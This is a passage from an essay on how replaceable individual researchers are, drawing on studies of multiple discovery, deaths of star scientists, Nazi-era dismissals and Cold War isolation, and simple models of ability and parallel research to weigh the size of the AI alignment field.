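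Structural biology, the study of proteins' three-dimensional shapes, provides better evidence. Researchers usually have to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these deposits to identify teams that had finished the same work without knowing of each other. Clancy reports that 2.9% of the proteins they studied, from 1999 to 2017, were multiple discoveries. The data bank holds almost every protein structure, so this figure comes from a nearly complete record, but it covers only one field and one well-defined kind of result.

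In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) looked for words that entered a field in several papers at once. From each of 6,456 papers by people interested in evolutionary medicine, they extracted the words that were much more frequent there than in ordinary American English. They counted a word as an innovation if it was new to the collection and appeared in every later year. Five innovations from 2007 to 2011 first appeared in more than one paper: metabolites, chromatin, triglyceride, epigenome and exome. Of the 22 papers that introduced them, 19 were independent, meaning they shared no authors and did not cite one another.

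A looser test, which required a new word to reappear in only one later year, gives 3,488 words. Of these, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate is nearer 2 or 3%, because some of those papers had the same authors. Even that may be too high, since two papers can use the same new word without making the same discovery. One of the five papers that introduced "triglyceride" was about rat lungs, and another was about metabolic disease in Samoa.

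Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cited inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs, many of them published back to back in the same journal issue. PubMed holds 29.3 million papers, so the pairs would amount to only a few in every 10,000. But the method misses many duplicate discoveries, because it can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three articles citing them together is available.

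Automated searches can also mistake several papers by the same authors for independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used a different citation method and checked 80 papers that the method picked out. Only 34 were independent discoveries whose authors acknowledged the other group. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers.

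The lowest rate comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ina Ganguli and two colleagues counted 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, against about 6.3 million successful applications in roughly the same period. Even if every decision involved a true duplicate, only 0.02% of the applications were duplicated. Many duplicates probably never reached a decision, because somebody first had to notice the overlap and think it worth contesting.

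The rate is far higher for famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, looked for rival inventors of about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found rivals for 105 of them, or 55%. For 72, or 38%, more than one inventor had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The proportion varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and showed no clear trend over time.

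The 55% figure is generous because Potter counted people who had only described an invention, if their idea could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926 but could not have built one with the materials of the time. The 38% figure better measures how replaceable the inventors were, although Potter could not always establish that the rivals had worked independently.

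In the Poisson model, a 38% share of multiples means that μ is about 0.9 and that inventors would miss 41% of such inventions if history ran again. The 2.9% share for proteins gives a μ of only 0.06, and 94% would be missed. Both the 41% and the 94% are probably too high, since the calculation ignores rivals who gave up when they heard that someone else had succeeded. But even for the most celebrated inventions, the observed share of multiples is far below the 95% that near-certain discovery would produce in this model.

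### How long a dropped idea would stay unfound

Clancy uses the rates of duplication to estimate how much later a discovery would have been made without the researcher who made it. Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a 2 to 3% chance that someone else publishes the result in that time. If the researcher drops the project and the yearly chance stays the same, the probability that nobody has published the result after 20 years is 54 to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰).

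If the project takes two years, the same 2 to 3% covers twice the time, and 74 to 82% of dropped ideas are still unfound after 20 years. Patent data suggest a similarly slow rate. Clancy estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions in the following decade, or 0.8% a year, based on how many applications examiners rejected because an earlier patent already covered the invention. He puts little weight on this figure because some of those applicants may have copied the earlier patent, and other inventors may have found it and never applied.

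The estimate depends on the length of the period for detecting a duplicate. Hill and Stein's figure covers teams that had finished their work when they learned that another team had beaten them, so the relevant period is the gap between finishing a structure and publishing it, which may be shorter than a whole project. At a duplication rate of 2.9%, 31% of dropped ideas would remain unfound after 20 years if the gap is six months, and 56% if it is a year.

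The yearly chance that someone else finds a dropped idea could rise as other researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field moves on to other subjects. If the chance starts at 2.5% and stays constant, 60% of dropped ideas are still unfound after 20 years. That share is only 22% if the chance grows by a tenth each year, and 80% if it shrinks by a tenth each year. Some evidence supports a falling chance, since scientific communities separated by war or by the Iron Curtain drifted toward different topics.

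Clancy's simple estimate also treats all ideas as equally likely to attract rivals, and there is good evidence that they are not. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known before starting work. Many more teams worked on the proteins with high predicted citations, and the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others. In Hagstrom's survey, highly cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. Valuable patents are also more likely to block a later application.

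This greatly changes the estimate for the most important ideas. Suppose nine in ten ideas have a 1% chance of being found in any year and the other one in ten, the promising ones, have a 20% chance, for an average of 2.9%. After 20 years, 74% of all dropped ideas would still be unfound, but only 1% of the promising ones. In Clancy's own example, an important idea with a 10% yearly chance of being found has only a 12% chance of being unfound after 20 years. He concludes that we can count on someone finding the main ideas, but not the more minor ones.

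However, 20 years is too long for a field with a deadline. If an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the median wait is 6.6 years, and 59% of such ideas would still be missing after five years. Reducing that share to 10% would require a yearly chance of 37%. If very capable AI is five years away, alignment could still lack an important method because one person left, even if the field has plenty of redundancy by the historical standards of science.

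Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people look for them. Osamu Shimomura, for example, discovered green fluorescent protein in the early 1960s while studying how jellyfish produce light, a subject with few researchers. Decades later it became a standard tool for making proteins visible inside living cells. By then several laboratories were trying to use it as a marker, so that use did not depend on any one of them, though the discovery of the protein may have depended on Shimomura.

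Potter is less worried, because his list includes inventions that people recognised as important only later, and multiples were still common. He calls this weak evidence, since he did not separate those inventions from ones whose value was obvious beforehand. For alignment, Clancy's distinction suggests that many researchers might solve a well-known problem, such as detecting deception in a language model, but very few may find a new way of stating the central problem, because others would not know to look for it.

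### Discoveries nobody else was near

Some people interested in AI safety have tried to compile the opposite of Merton's list, a list of discoveries that would otherwise have come much later, in the hope of learning how to make more of them. Their candidates include Einstein's general relativity, Claude Shannon's information theory, Alfred Wegener's continental drift and Barbara McClintock's discovery that genes can move along a chromosome. They also include logical induction, a result from MIRI about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The nominations came from readers' memories and from chatbots, and the contributors often disagreed.

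General relativity shows how hard these judgments are. One contributor removed it from a list of candidates as a known multiple, presumably because the mathematician David Hilbert reached its final equations in 1915, at almost the same time as Einstein. But Hilbert was working on a problem Einstein had set up. Einstein had proposed in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had published a theory in which gravity curves space and time. Hilbert's work is therefore good evidence that somebody would have finished the theory soon after 1913, but much weaker evidence that anyone else would have started it.

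Special relativity is a weaker example of a discovery that depended on one person. Einstein later wrote that it was ripe for discovery in 1905, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. Evidently, even one person's discoveries can differ in how close others were to making them.

Thomas Hancock developed a process in England similar to the one Charles Goodyear used to vulcanise rubber, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently began only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. A historian who knew only the dates of the two inventions would wrongly conclude that the two men had invented the process independently.

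Whether a discovery is a singleton also depends on what counts as making it. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, gives the example of X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895 after seeing an image of his own bones. Two men in Pennsylvania had made similar pictures about six years earlier and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the tube that produced the rays, had noticed that photographic plates fogged near it and returned them to the manufacturer as defective. X-rays were a multiple discovery if seeing the effect is enough to count, but Röntgen may have been the only one who recognised that it needed explaining.

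Penicillin is similar. Other people had seen mould prevent bacteria from growing some 50 years before Alexander Fleming did, but only Fleming's observation led to antibiotics. Those earlier observations suggest that someone would probably have seen the effect again without Fleming, but that another half-century could have passed before anybody followed it up.

The greatest obstacle to showing that no one else would have made a discovery is that other researchers usually read about it before they have had time to make it themselves. The best evidence therefore comes from discoveries that other people did not learn about. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek kept his method for making lenses secret in the 17th century, and many years passed before microscopes as powerful as his became widely available. Greek philosophers argued that the Earth is a sphere in the fourth century BC, but Chinese scholars had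 still not adopted the idea when Jesuit missionaries introduced it some 2,000 years later.

Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance are the standard example. He published them in 1866, almost everyone ignored them, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900, so the delay was at least 34 years. This delay is measurable because his work was neglected, but that neglect also means he did little to speed up genetics, which began in earnest only after the rediscovery. By contrast, engineers took up Shannon's theory soon after he published it in 1948, so his lead can be estimated only from what his rivals had already worked out by then.

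## What happens when leading scientists are lost

Prizes and citation counts describe a field that still has its leading scientists, but when one of them dies suddenly, researchers can see how the field does without that person. A sudden death is also unrelated to how promising the subject is. Scientists who choose to leave a subject may do so because it has run out of good problems, and then it would have declined even if they had stayed.

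Researchers still need a comparison group, because output also changes with scientists' age and the popularity of their subjects. Suppose a dead scientist's co-authors go from 10 papers a year to 12, while similar co-authors of living scientists go from 10 to 13. The dead scientist's co-authors publish more than before, but 8% less than they probably would have had the scientist lived (12/13 = 0.92). Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the death, both groups' output would have changed at the same rate, so researchers check whether it did so before the death.

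### What co-authors lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang used this method on American medical research. They started with 10,349 elite life scientists who stood out for their citations, funding, patents or prizes. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of these scientists died suddenly, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The study followed 5,267 co-authors of those who died, all faculty members at US medical schools. It matched nearly all of them with researchers who had had similar careers up to then but whose star co-author was still alive. It then counted their papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

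After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. This was partly because they lost the papers they would have written with the star, but their other output also fell, by 5.3%. The decline took three or four years to show clearly and showed no sign of reversing.

Losing a partner on current projects cannot explain all of the drop in co-authors' output. At least half of the co-authors had written only one paper with the star, and on average their last joint paper was nine years old. The average star had 47 co-authors, so a 5.3% drop for each adds up to the output of about two and a half co-authors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

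Co-authors whose ideas were closest to the star's lost the most. Azoulay and colleagues measured this closeness by comparing the subject keywords on papers that the star and the co-author had written separately. For the quarter of co-authors with the most overlap, the estimated fall was about 17%, compared with 6% for the rest. Co-authors at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Co-authors of stars with connections to grant panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American medical research, also lost no more than others.

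This suggests that the co-authors lost ideas more than favours, although Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that some stars had helped their co-authors with journal editors. The data also leave out students who never got a faculty job, and those students may have lost the most.

### Who fills the gap

When a leading scientist dies, the loss to co-authors might be an opportunity for other researchers. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by looking at whole subfields.

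Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Of these, 185 died suddenly and 229 after a long illness, and the main results held for both groups. The researchers used PubMed's software to find papers on the same subject as each paper that a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years, and they treated each resulting set of papers as a subfield. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost an elite scientist with 31,142 similar ones whose elite scientists were still alive.

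After the star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield and everyone else published 8.6% more, both relative to the comparison group. These figures exclude the star's own papers. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the subfield's total output rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

Most of the increase came from papers that later became influential. The table shows the change in the number of papers by non-collaborators, grouped by how often other scientists eventually cited each paper.

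| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Chance could easily explain the changes for the lower three quarters, but not the others. The increase came mostly from newcomers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research, much of it from other subfields.

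It is less clear why non-collaborators had stayed away while the star was alive. Few stars could have blocked them directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. But non-collaborators' output rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with only 4% after the death of a less-cited one. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Outsiders may instead have expected the star to solve the best problems first, and so worked on something else.

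Outsiders could enter some subfields more easily than others. The next table covers only subfields that lost one of the more-cited stars. For each characteristic, it compares the half of these subfields with lower values to the half with higher values.

| Characteristic of the subfield | Rise in outsiders' papers, lower half | Rise in outsiders' papers, higher half |
|---|---|---|
| How closely its papers resemble one another | 22% | 7% |
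| How often its authors write within closed groups | 14% | 7% |
| Share of its NIH funding that supports the star's collaborators | 19% | 9% |

Outsiders therefore seem to have struggled more where researchers already agreed on the questions and methods, or where the star's collaborators had most of the money. Where unusually many of those collaborators had sat on NIH grant panels, there was no increase. But these are correlations, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

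The deaths did not clearly benefit science as a whole. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. An earlier version of the study, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015, revised 2018), concluded that stars tend to hold on to their positions "a bit too long". Activity rose most in subfields that had been losing momentum before the star died, which supports this conclusion. But most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small for older stars, who had presumably held their positions longest.

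### The professors Nazi Germany dismissed

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the dismissals to study what happened to the professors' students, colleagues and departments.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) examines the students, using data on all 690 people with known records who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. By the end of 1934, 41 of the 224 mathematics professors (18%) had lost their posts. They had accounted for 47% of the output, measured by citations to papers in leading journals. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

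Good students tend to choose good departments, so a simple comparison between departments would exaggerate the value of good teachers. Waldinger instead looked at departments that the dismissals had made better or worse, and compared the change in their students' results with the change in departments that lost nobody. He measured a department's quality by the average citation-weighted output of its professors, and the table gives his estimates for a one-standard-deviation increase in quality.

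| Student's outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Wrote anything that other mathematicians cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and some lasted a whole career. Other Nazi policies also harmed students, but they applied to every university, so they should not create differences between departments. The results also held when Waldinger left out Jewish students. But he measured the average quality of a department, so the estimates do not show how much one outstanding supervisor helped a student.

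Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used records from 1925 to 1938 to follow the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed at German universities when their colleagues were dismissed. Losing colleagues did not reduce their output, even when the people who left were of very high quality. This agrees with the American finding that working at the star's institution made no difference. In an early version of the study, however, Waldinger found that losing a co-author of average quality did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

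*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists with the Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others, because stars attract other successful scientists.

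A department's output can therefore fall for decades even if no remaining professor becomes less productive. It loses the work of the people who left, then fails to hire equally good successors, and its students do worse. But science did not always lose the work of the scholars dismissed from German departments. Most of them emigrated, and many continued their research abroad. Richard Courant, dismissed from Göttingen, founded a leading mathematics institute in New York.

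More recent evidence also suggests that people are harder to replace than buildings. *War and Science in Ukraine* reports physical destruction at 22% of the country's top universities since the Russian invasion, but its data suggest that Ukrainian research output has fallen mainly because of the loss of scientists. But Waldinger warned on the Impact of Social Sciences blog that science relies much more on expensive equipment now than in the 1930s, so his historical results may not be a reliable guide to current policy.

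### Ideas that did not cross a border

Scientists who die or are dismissed have usually already published their best-known ideas, which others can keep using. Their loss therefore shows what they would have contributed in their remaining years, but not what would have happened if they had never worked in the field. Periods when groups of scientists were cut off from each other come closer to showing this, because one group had to work without ideas that the other already had.

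The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. Clancy reports that Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85% from its prewar level.

Iaria and colleagues also used the words in paper titles to measure whether the two sides were working on the same subjects. They compared each paper with the five most similar papers from its own side and the five most similar from the enemy side. The gap in similarity widened every year during the war. It stopped widening after the war, but the two sides did not fully converge again.

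Research on the two sides diverged within about four years, whereas it should have continued along much the same lines if most discoveries were inevitable. The war itself may have caused some of this divergence by giving scientists in each country different military problems to work on. Titles also show only a paper's subject, so the two sides could have reached some of the same results in papers with different titles.

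The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. In 2012 the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied how American mathematics changed after the collapse of the Soviet Union made Soviet mathematicians and their work accessible. One of their examples is Andrey Kolmogorov, who obtained major results in probability from the 1930s onwards and spent four decades training gifted students at Moscow State University. One of those students, Vladimir Arnold, solved one of Hilbert's famous problems of 1900 as a teenager and later founded symplectic topology, a branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest.

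Isolation also left some Americans stuck on problems that Soviet mathematicians knew how to approach. Persi Diaconis of Harvard spent 20 years on one problem and asked everyone in America who seemed likely to know the answer. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work on such problems.

This is some of the best evidence that a large and talented field can miss an entire line of research for decades. It is unclear how much of that was due to Kolmogorov himself, because his school also had a steady supply of excellent students and 40 years to develop. It is also not clear that lacking these ideas held back American mathematics as a whole. The share of American citations going to Soviet papers rose sharply once the barrier fell, but Clancy notes that the total number of papers and of citations to them changed little.

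### How the findings fit together

The studies measured different people's output, which is why they seem to disagree about whether leading scientists matter. Leading scientists make their students and co-authors more productive but do little for colleagues who only work nearby. Ideas evidently pass between people who work together or think about the same problems. A school such as Kolmogorov's is a long chain of such working relationships, which may be why nobody in America reproduced it.

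Newcomers can make up for the lost quantity of work in a subfield within a few years, but they do not continue it in the same direction. This can help if the star's approach had stopped producing much, as the highly cited papers by outsiders suggest. But if the star's approach was the right one, the field may lose it even if the number of papers does not fall. Citations would not reveal this loss, because the papers that would have continued the star's work were never written.

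### From medical research to a field of hundreds

American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, while McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked in technical AI safety. Individual subfields are closer in size. In the study of 452 deaths, medical subfields averaged only about 76 papers when a star scientist died, and some alignment research directions are at least that large. But a medical subfield has thousands of scientists with the right training in neighboring fields, and the newcomers in the study came from this group.

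Empirical alignment research can draw newcomers from machine learning, and they might bring better methods if a leading researcher left. Agent foundations and theoretical alignment have a dozen or so researchers, and few people in other fields have the background to replace one of them.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or to fields that depend on huge shared equipment, such as particle physics. Conceptual alignment resembles pure mathematics in this respect, and experiments on the largest AI models resemble particle physics. In the working-paper version, they expected insiders to take over where research needs expensive equipment, because the rules for using that equipment tend to favour insiders. Similarly, an AI company decides who may experiment on its unreleased models, so an outsider with a good idea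 may be unable to test it.

They also point out that a dominant figure may help a new field, when researchers need shared assumptions and methods before they can build on one another's work. They cannot test this with their data. The idea could apply to alignment, which is much younger than most medical subfields, but a young field can also settle too early on the wrong assumptions.

After a star's death, it took about five years for the increase in outsiders' papers to fully offset the fall in collaborators' papers. Medical researchers can usually wait that long, but alignment researchers have a deadline and may not be able to.

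## How ability, numbers and time combine

A field that loses its best researcher can try to recruit a replacement. How many people it would need to recruit to find someone as good depends on how unequal researchers' abilities are and on who has already joined. Whether the replacement would produce results in time depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence. A simple model can combine ability, numbers and time, and can account for both rare individuals and the size of the field.

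### The best of many attempts

In some research, only the best result matters. If ten groups look for a way to supervise very capable AI and one method works far better than the rest, every developer can use that one, and the other nine add little. The economist Charles Jones treats all ideas this way in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). In his model, each idea is a random draw from a distribution of quality, and the economy uses only the best one so far.

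The same reasoning can apply to people. Suppose researchers' abilities follow a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. The share of researchers with more than x times the lowest ability is then 1/x^α, where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means more extreme values. With α = 2, one researcher in 100 has more than 10 times the lowest ability, and one in 10,000 has more than 100 times.

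Among N researchers, the expected number above x is N/x^α. This equals one when x = N^(1/α), so the best researcher should be near that level. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives this shortcut and a full derivation. More precisely, the best researcher's average level for large N is N^(1/α) times a constant, which *Extreme bandits* (2026) gives as Γ(1 − 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function. For α = 2 the constant is about 1.8, so the best of 600 researchers is on average 43 times the lowest level, and the best of 1,200 is 61 times.

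Doubling the field therefore multiplies the expected ability of its best researcher by 2^(1/α). The table also shows the top 1%'s share of the field's total ability.

| Tail exponent α | Rise in the expected best when the field doubles | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 88% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 22% |
| 2 | 41% | 10% |
| 3 | 26% | 5% |

A reader of Soares's argument about stacking simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution and found that the largest draw grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws. That happens only if the tail exponent, α, is close to 1, in which case the top 1% of people hold about two thirds of the total. Citations are less concentrated. For papers from 1981 with at least 100 citations, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports figures that imply an α of about 2.

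The best researcher is hard to replace even in a large field. With α = 2, the second-best person is on average half as good as the best, whatever the size of the field. If the best of 600 researchers left, the field would need about 520 randomly chosen recruits to bring its expected best back to the old level. The calculation is therefore consistent with both positions on alignment, including Woods and Ace's idea that a large field is a way to find a rare person.

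Growth in the field raises the top person's expected ability less if ability follows a lognormal distribution. Q is a researcher's personal multiplier on a paper's citations. With the spread of Q that Janosov and colleagues found in theoretical computer science, the top person in a field of 600 should have a Q about 6.9 times the median. In a field of 1,200 it would be 7.9 times the median, a rise of 15%. With the narrower spread that Sinatra and colleagues found in physics, the rise is 10%.

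Each doubling of a lognormal field also raises the top level by a smaller percentage than the one before. With the computer science figures, growing from 10 people to 20 raises it by 27%, while growing from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it by 12%. Jones finds that, ignoring constants, the best of K lognormal draws grows like exp(√log K), which is slower than any fixed positive power of K. The two distributions differ most at the very top, where a field of a few hundred people has too few cases to tell them apart.

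### If the ablest people join first

So far we have treated every new researcher as a random draw. Jones shows that after K random draws, the next one has on average a 1 in K chance of beating all the others, whatever the distribution. The next recruit to a field of 600 would therefore have about a 1 in 600 chance of becoming its best researcher. If another 600 people joined, there would be a 50% chance that at least one of them was better than everyone already there.

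These odds are too high if the ablest people tend to join early. If there is a 90% chance that the ablest person who would ever join has already done so, the chance that 600 newcomers include someone better than the current best is at most 10%. If people joined strictly from most to least able, that chance would be zero, though the newcomers could still do useful work.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, found signs of such an order in the United States. Between 1960 and 2017 the share of the workforce in research tripled, and they estimated that researchers' average ability fell 49%. They inferred ability from earnings. For example, people who moved from research to other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests the researchers closest to leaving were weaker than average.

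If the number of researchers triples and their average ability falls to 51% of its original level, their total ability rises to about 1.5 times what it was. The additional researchers would then be, on average, only about a quarter as able as the original group. The estimate of a 49% fall in average ability comes from a November 2024 draft of a paper that Ekerdt and Wu were still revising in July 2026. They attribute the fall mainly to the growth of college education. Among college graduates, the share going into research fell, which slightly raised researchers' average ability.

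Alignment probably follows this order less closely than American research as a whole. When the field was small, most people who could do the work had never considered it, and those who joined early had to be convinced by an unusual problem. One reader of Soares's argument noted that about 200,000 people worldwide are four standard deviations above average in ability, while only about 300 people worked on anything resembling AI safety. Many of the 200,000 would have no interest in alignment or talent for it, but the best possible alignment researcher was unlikely to be among the 300 already.

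### Time that more people cannot save

Adding an able researcher may still not bring a solution sooner. Soares says that researchers "stack" if quadrupling a highly skilled team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time, and he thinks alignment researchers mostly do not stack. In his view, the research programmes of Christiano and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky do not help each other, and each of the other able researchers he names took a different direction from both. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one such researcher about twice as fast.

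Soares attributes this to the very large number of possible approaches and to how differently people think. Few people have an intuition that could lead to a solution, and most cannot make progress without one. Each new person who has such an intuition is therefore likely to follow it in a new direction. Soares considers this normal and healthy for a young field. He tried several ways to get people who could lead research to work in the same direction and failed, though he accepts that others might succeed.

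In his deliberately crude example, every research direction would succeed after 30 years of work. Ten people who each started a different direction today would all finish in year 30, no sooner than one person working alone.

Several readers objected to the fixed 30 years, because nobody knows how long any path is. Suppose instead that the time to success follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years. The chance that one path is still unfinished after t years is then e^(−t/30). For n independent paths, the chance that all are unfinished is this number raised to the nth power, or e^(−nt/30). The time to the first success therefore also follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 30/n years. Ten paths would produce a first success after three years on average, the same time ten researchers would take on one path if their efforts added up perfectly.

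The exponential distribution, however, assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, so a group that has worked for 20 years without success is no closer to it than one that has just started. This might describe a search for a lucky idea, but it poorly describes the development of a theory in which each result depends on the one before.

A more plausible path combines serial work with search. Suppose each attempt needs 10 years of serial work, which adding people can't shorten, followed by a search of random length that takes 20 years on average. With n independent attempts running in parallel, the expected wait for the first success is 10 + 20/n years.

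| Number of paths | Every path takes 30 years | Random length, mean 30 years | 10 fixed years, then a random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 30 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 20 | 30 years | 1.5 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 0.3 years | 10.2 years |

In the last column, the first nine additional paths save 18 years and the next 90 save less than two. Those later paths could still matter if there is a deadline. If very capable AI arrives in year 12, ten paths have a 63% chance of producing a solution in time, and 20 have an 86% chance. If it arrives in year nine, no number of paths would produce a solution in time.

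### What the result depends on

The benefit of extra paths also depends on whether groups can use one another's results. Suppose each path has three stages, each of random length with a mean of 10 years. If ten groups work in isolation, the first one finishes after 9.7 years on average. If all ten can start the next stage as soon as one finishes the current one, each stage takes one year on average and the whole path takes three.

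Groups can share their progress like this only if they are going in the same direction, and Soares failed to arrange that. One reader thought a weaker kind of sharing happens anyway, because newcomers can see what others have tried and go more directly toward a promising approach. Soares also expects later researchers to learn from earlier failures, but he is less hopeful. He thinks that perhaps only people who grew up with the field's partial successes will be able to see a workable path, in which case the field has to wait for them.

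Soares's example also assumes that every direction succeeds. Other readers thought that most directions lead nowhere and that nobody can tell which ones will work without trying them. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of working, a single direction will probably fail, ten have a 65% chance of including one that works, and 30 have a 96% chance. More researchers would make success more likely, even if every successful direction took exactly 30 years. These percentages hold only if the directions fail independently. If there is a 50% chance that they all rest on the same mistake, adding more of them cannot raise the chance of success above 50%.

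The calculations also assume that researchers would recognise a success. Suppose one direction in ten leads to a sound alignment method, while the other nine lead to methods that look finished but would fail on a very capable AI. Out of 100 methods, a test that passes every sound one and a tenth of the unsound ones would pass 10 sound and 9 unsound methods, so a method that passed would have a 53% chance of being sound. If the test passed half of the unsound methods, that chance would fall to 18%. Adding more directions would produce a passing method sooner, but that method would be no more likely to be sound.

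This is a serious problem for conceptual alignment, because nobody can yet test a method on the systems it is meant for. More researchers could help by working on better tests, but if they only propose more methods, they could lead a developer to rely on a bad one sooner.

### Person-years and serial years

Some people measure the task by total effort instead. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares alignment, in person-years, to building the steam engine and the Apollo programme, and gives a rough guess that the field is 10 to 20% of the way to a solution. It recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

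In another example, Soares shows how such totals can mislead. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years because their steps must be done in order. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years. Six hundred people could do 1,000 person-years of work in 20 months, but they would still need 25 years to finish.

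Soares thinks theoretical work is much more serial than work close to observing existing models. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, fields often build on slightly wrong concepts until a younger generation, trained in them, finds better ones. A field that had to go through this three times could hardly do it in five years, however many people it had.

The counterargument is that alignment may be more like machine learning, which did not need decades of building new concepts. Another reader pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineers can divide their work much more easily, as the rapid development of wartime technology shows. The reply was that engineers can divide their work once they know what they are trying to build, which nobody yet knows for alignment.

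Parallel work can save serial time indirectly. One reader noted that Soares's division assumes someone already knows which serial problem to work on. If ten short experiments show that a theory starts from a false assumption, they could save a researcher from spending many years developing it.

### Researchers who get in one another's way

Two groups count as two attempts only if they try different things. Economists call the loss from overlapping work the stepping-on-toes effect, and they include it in a standard equation for the growth of knowledge. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the equation to AI:

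Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it is improving, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent β measures how much harder further growth becomes as technology advances. The duplication exponent λ measures how progress changes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1.

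| Duplication exponent λ | Progress with twice the researchers | Researchers needed for twice the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 32 times |

The lower two values come from the literature. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour, the measure most relevant to adding people. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75, a value it takes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

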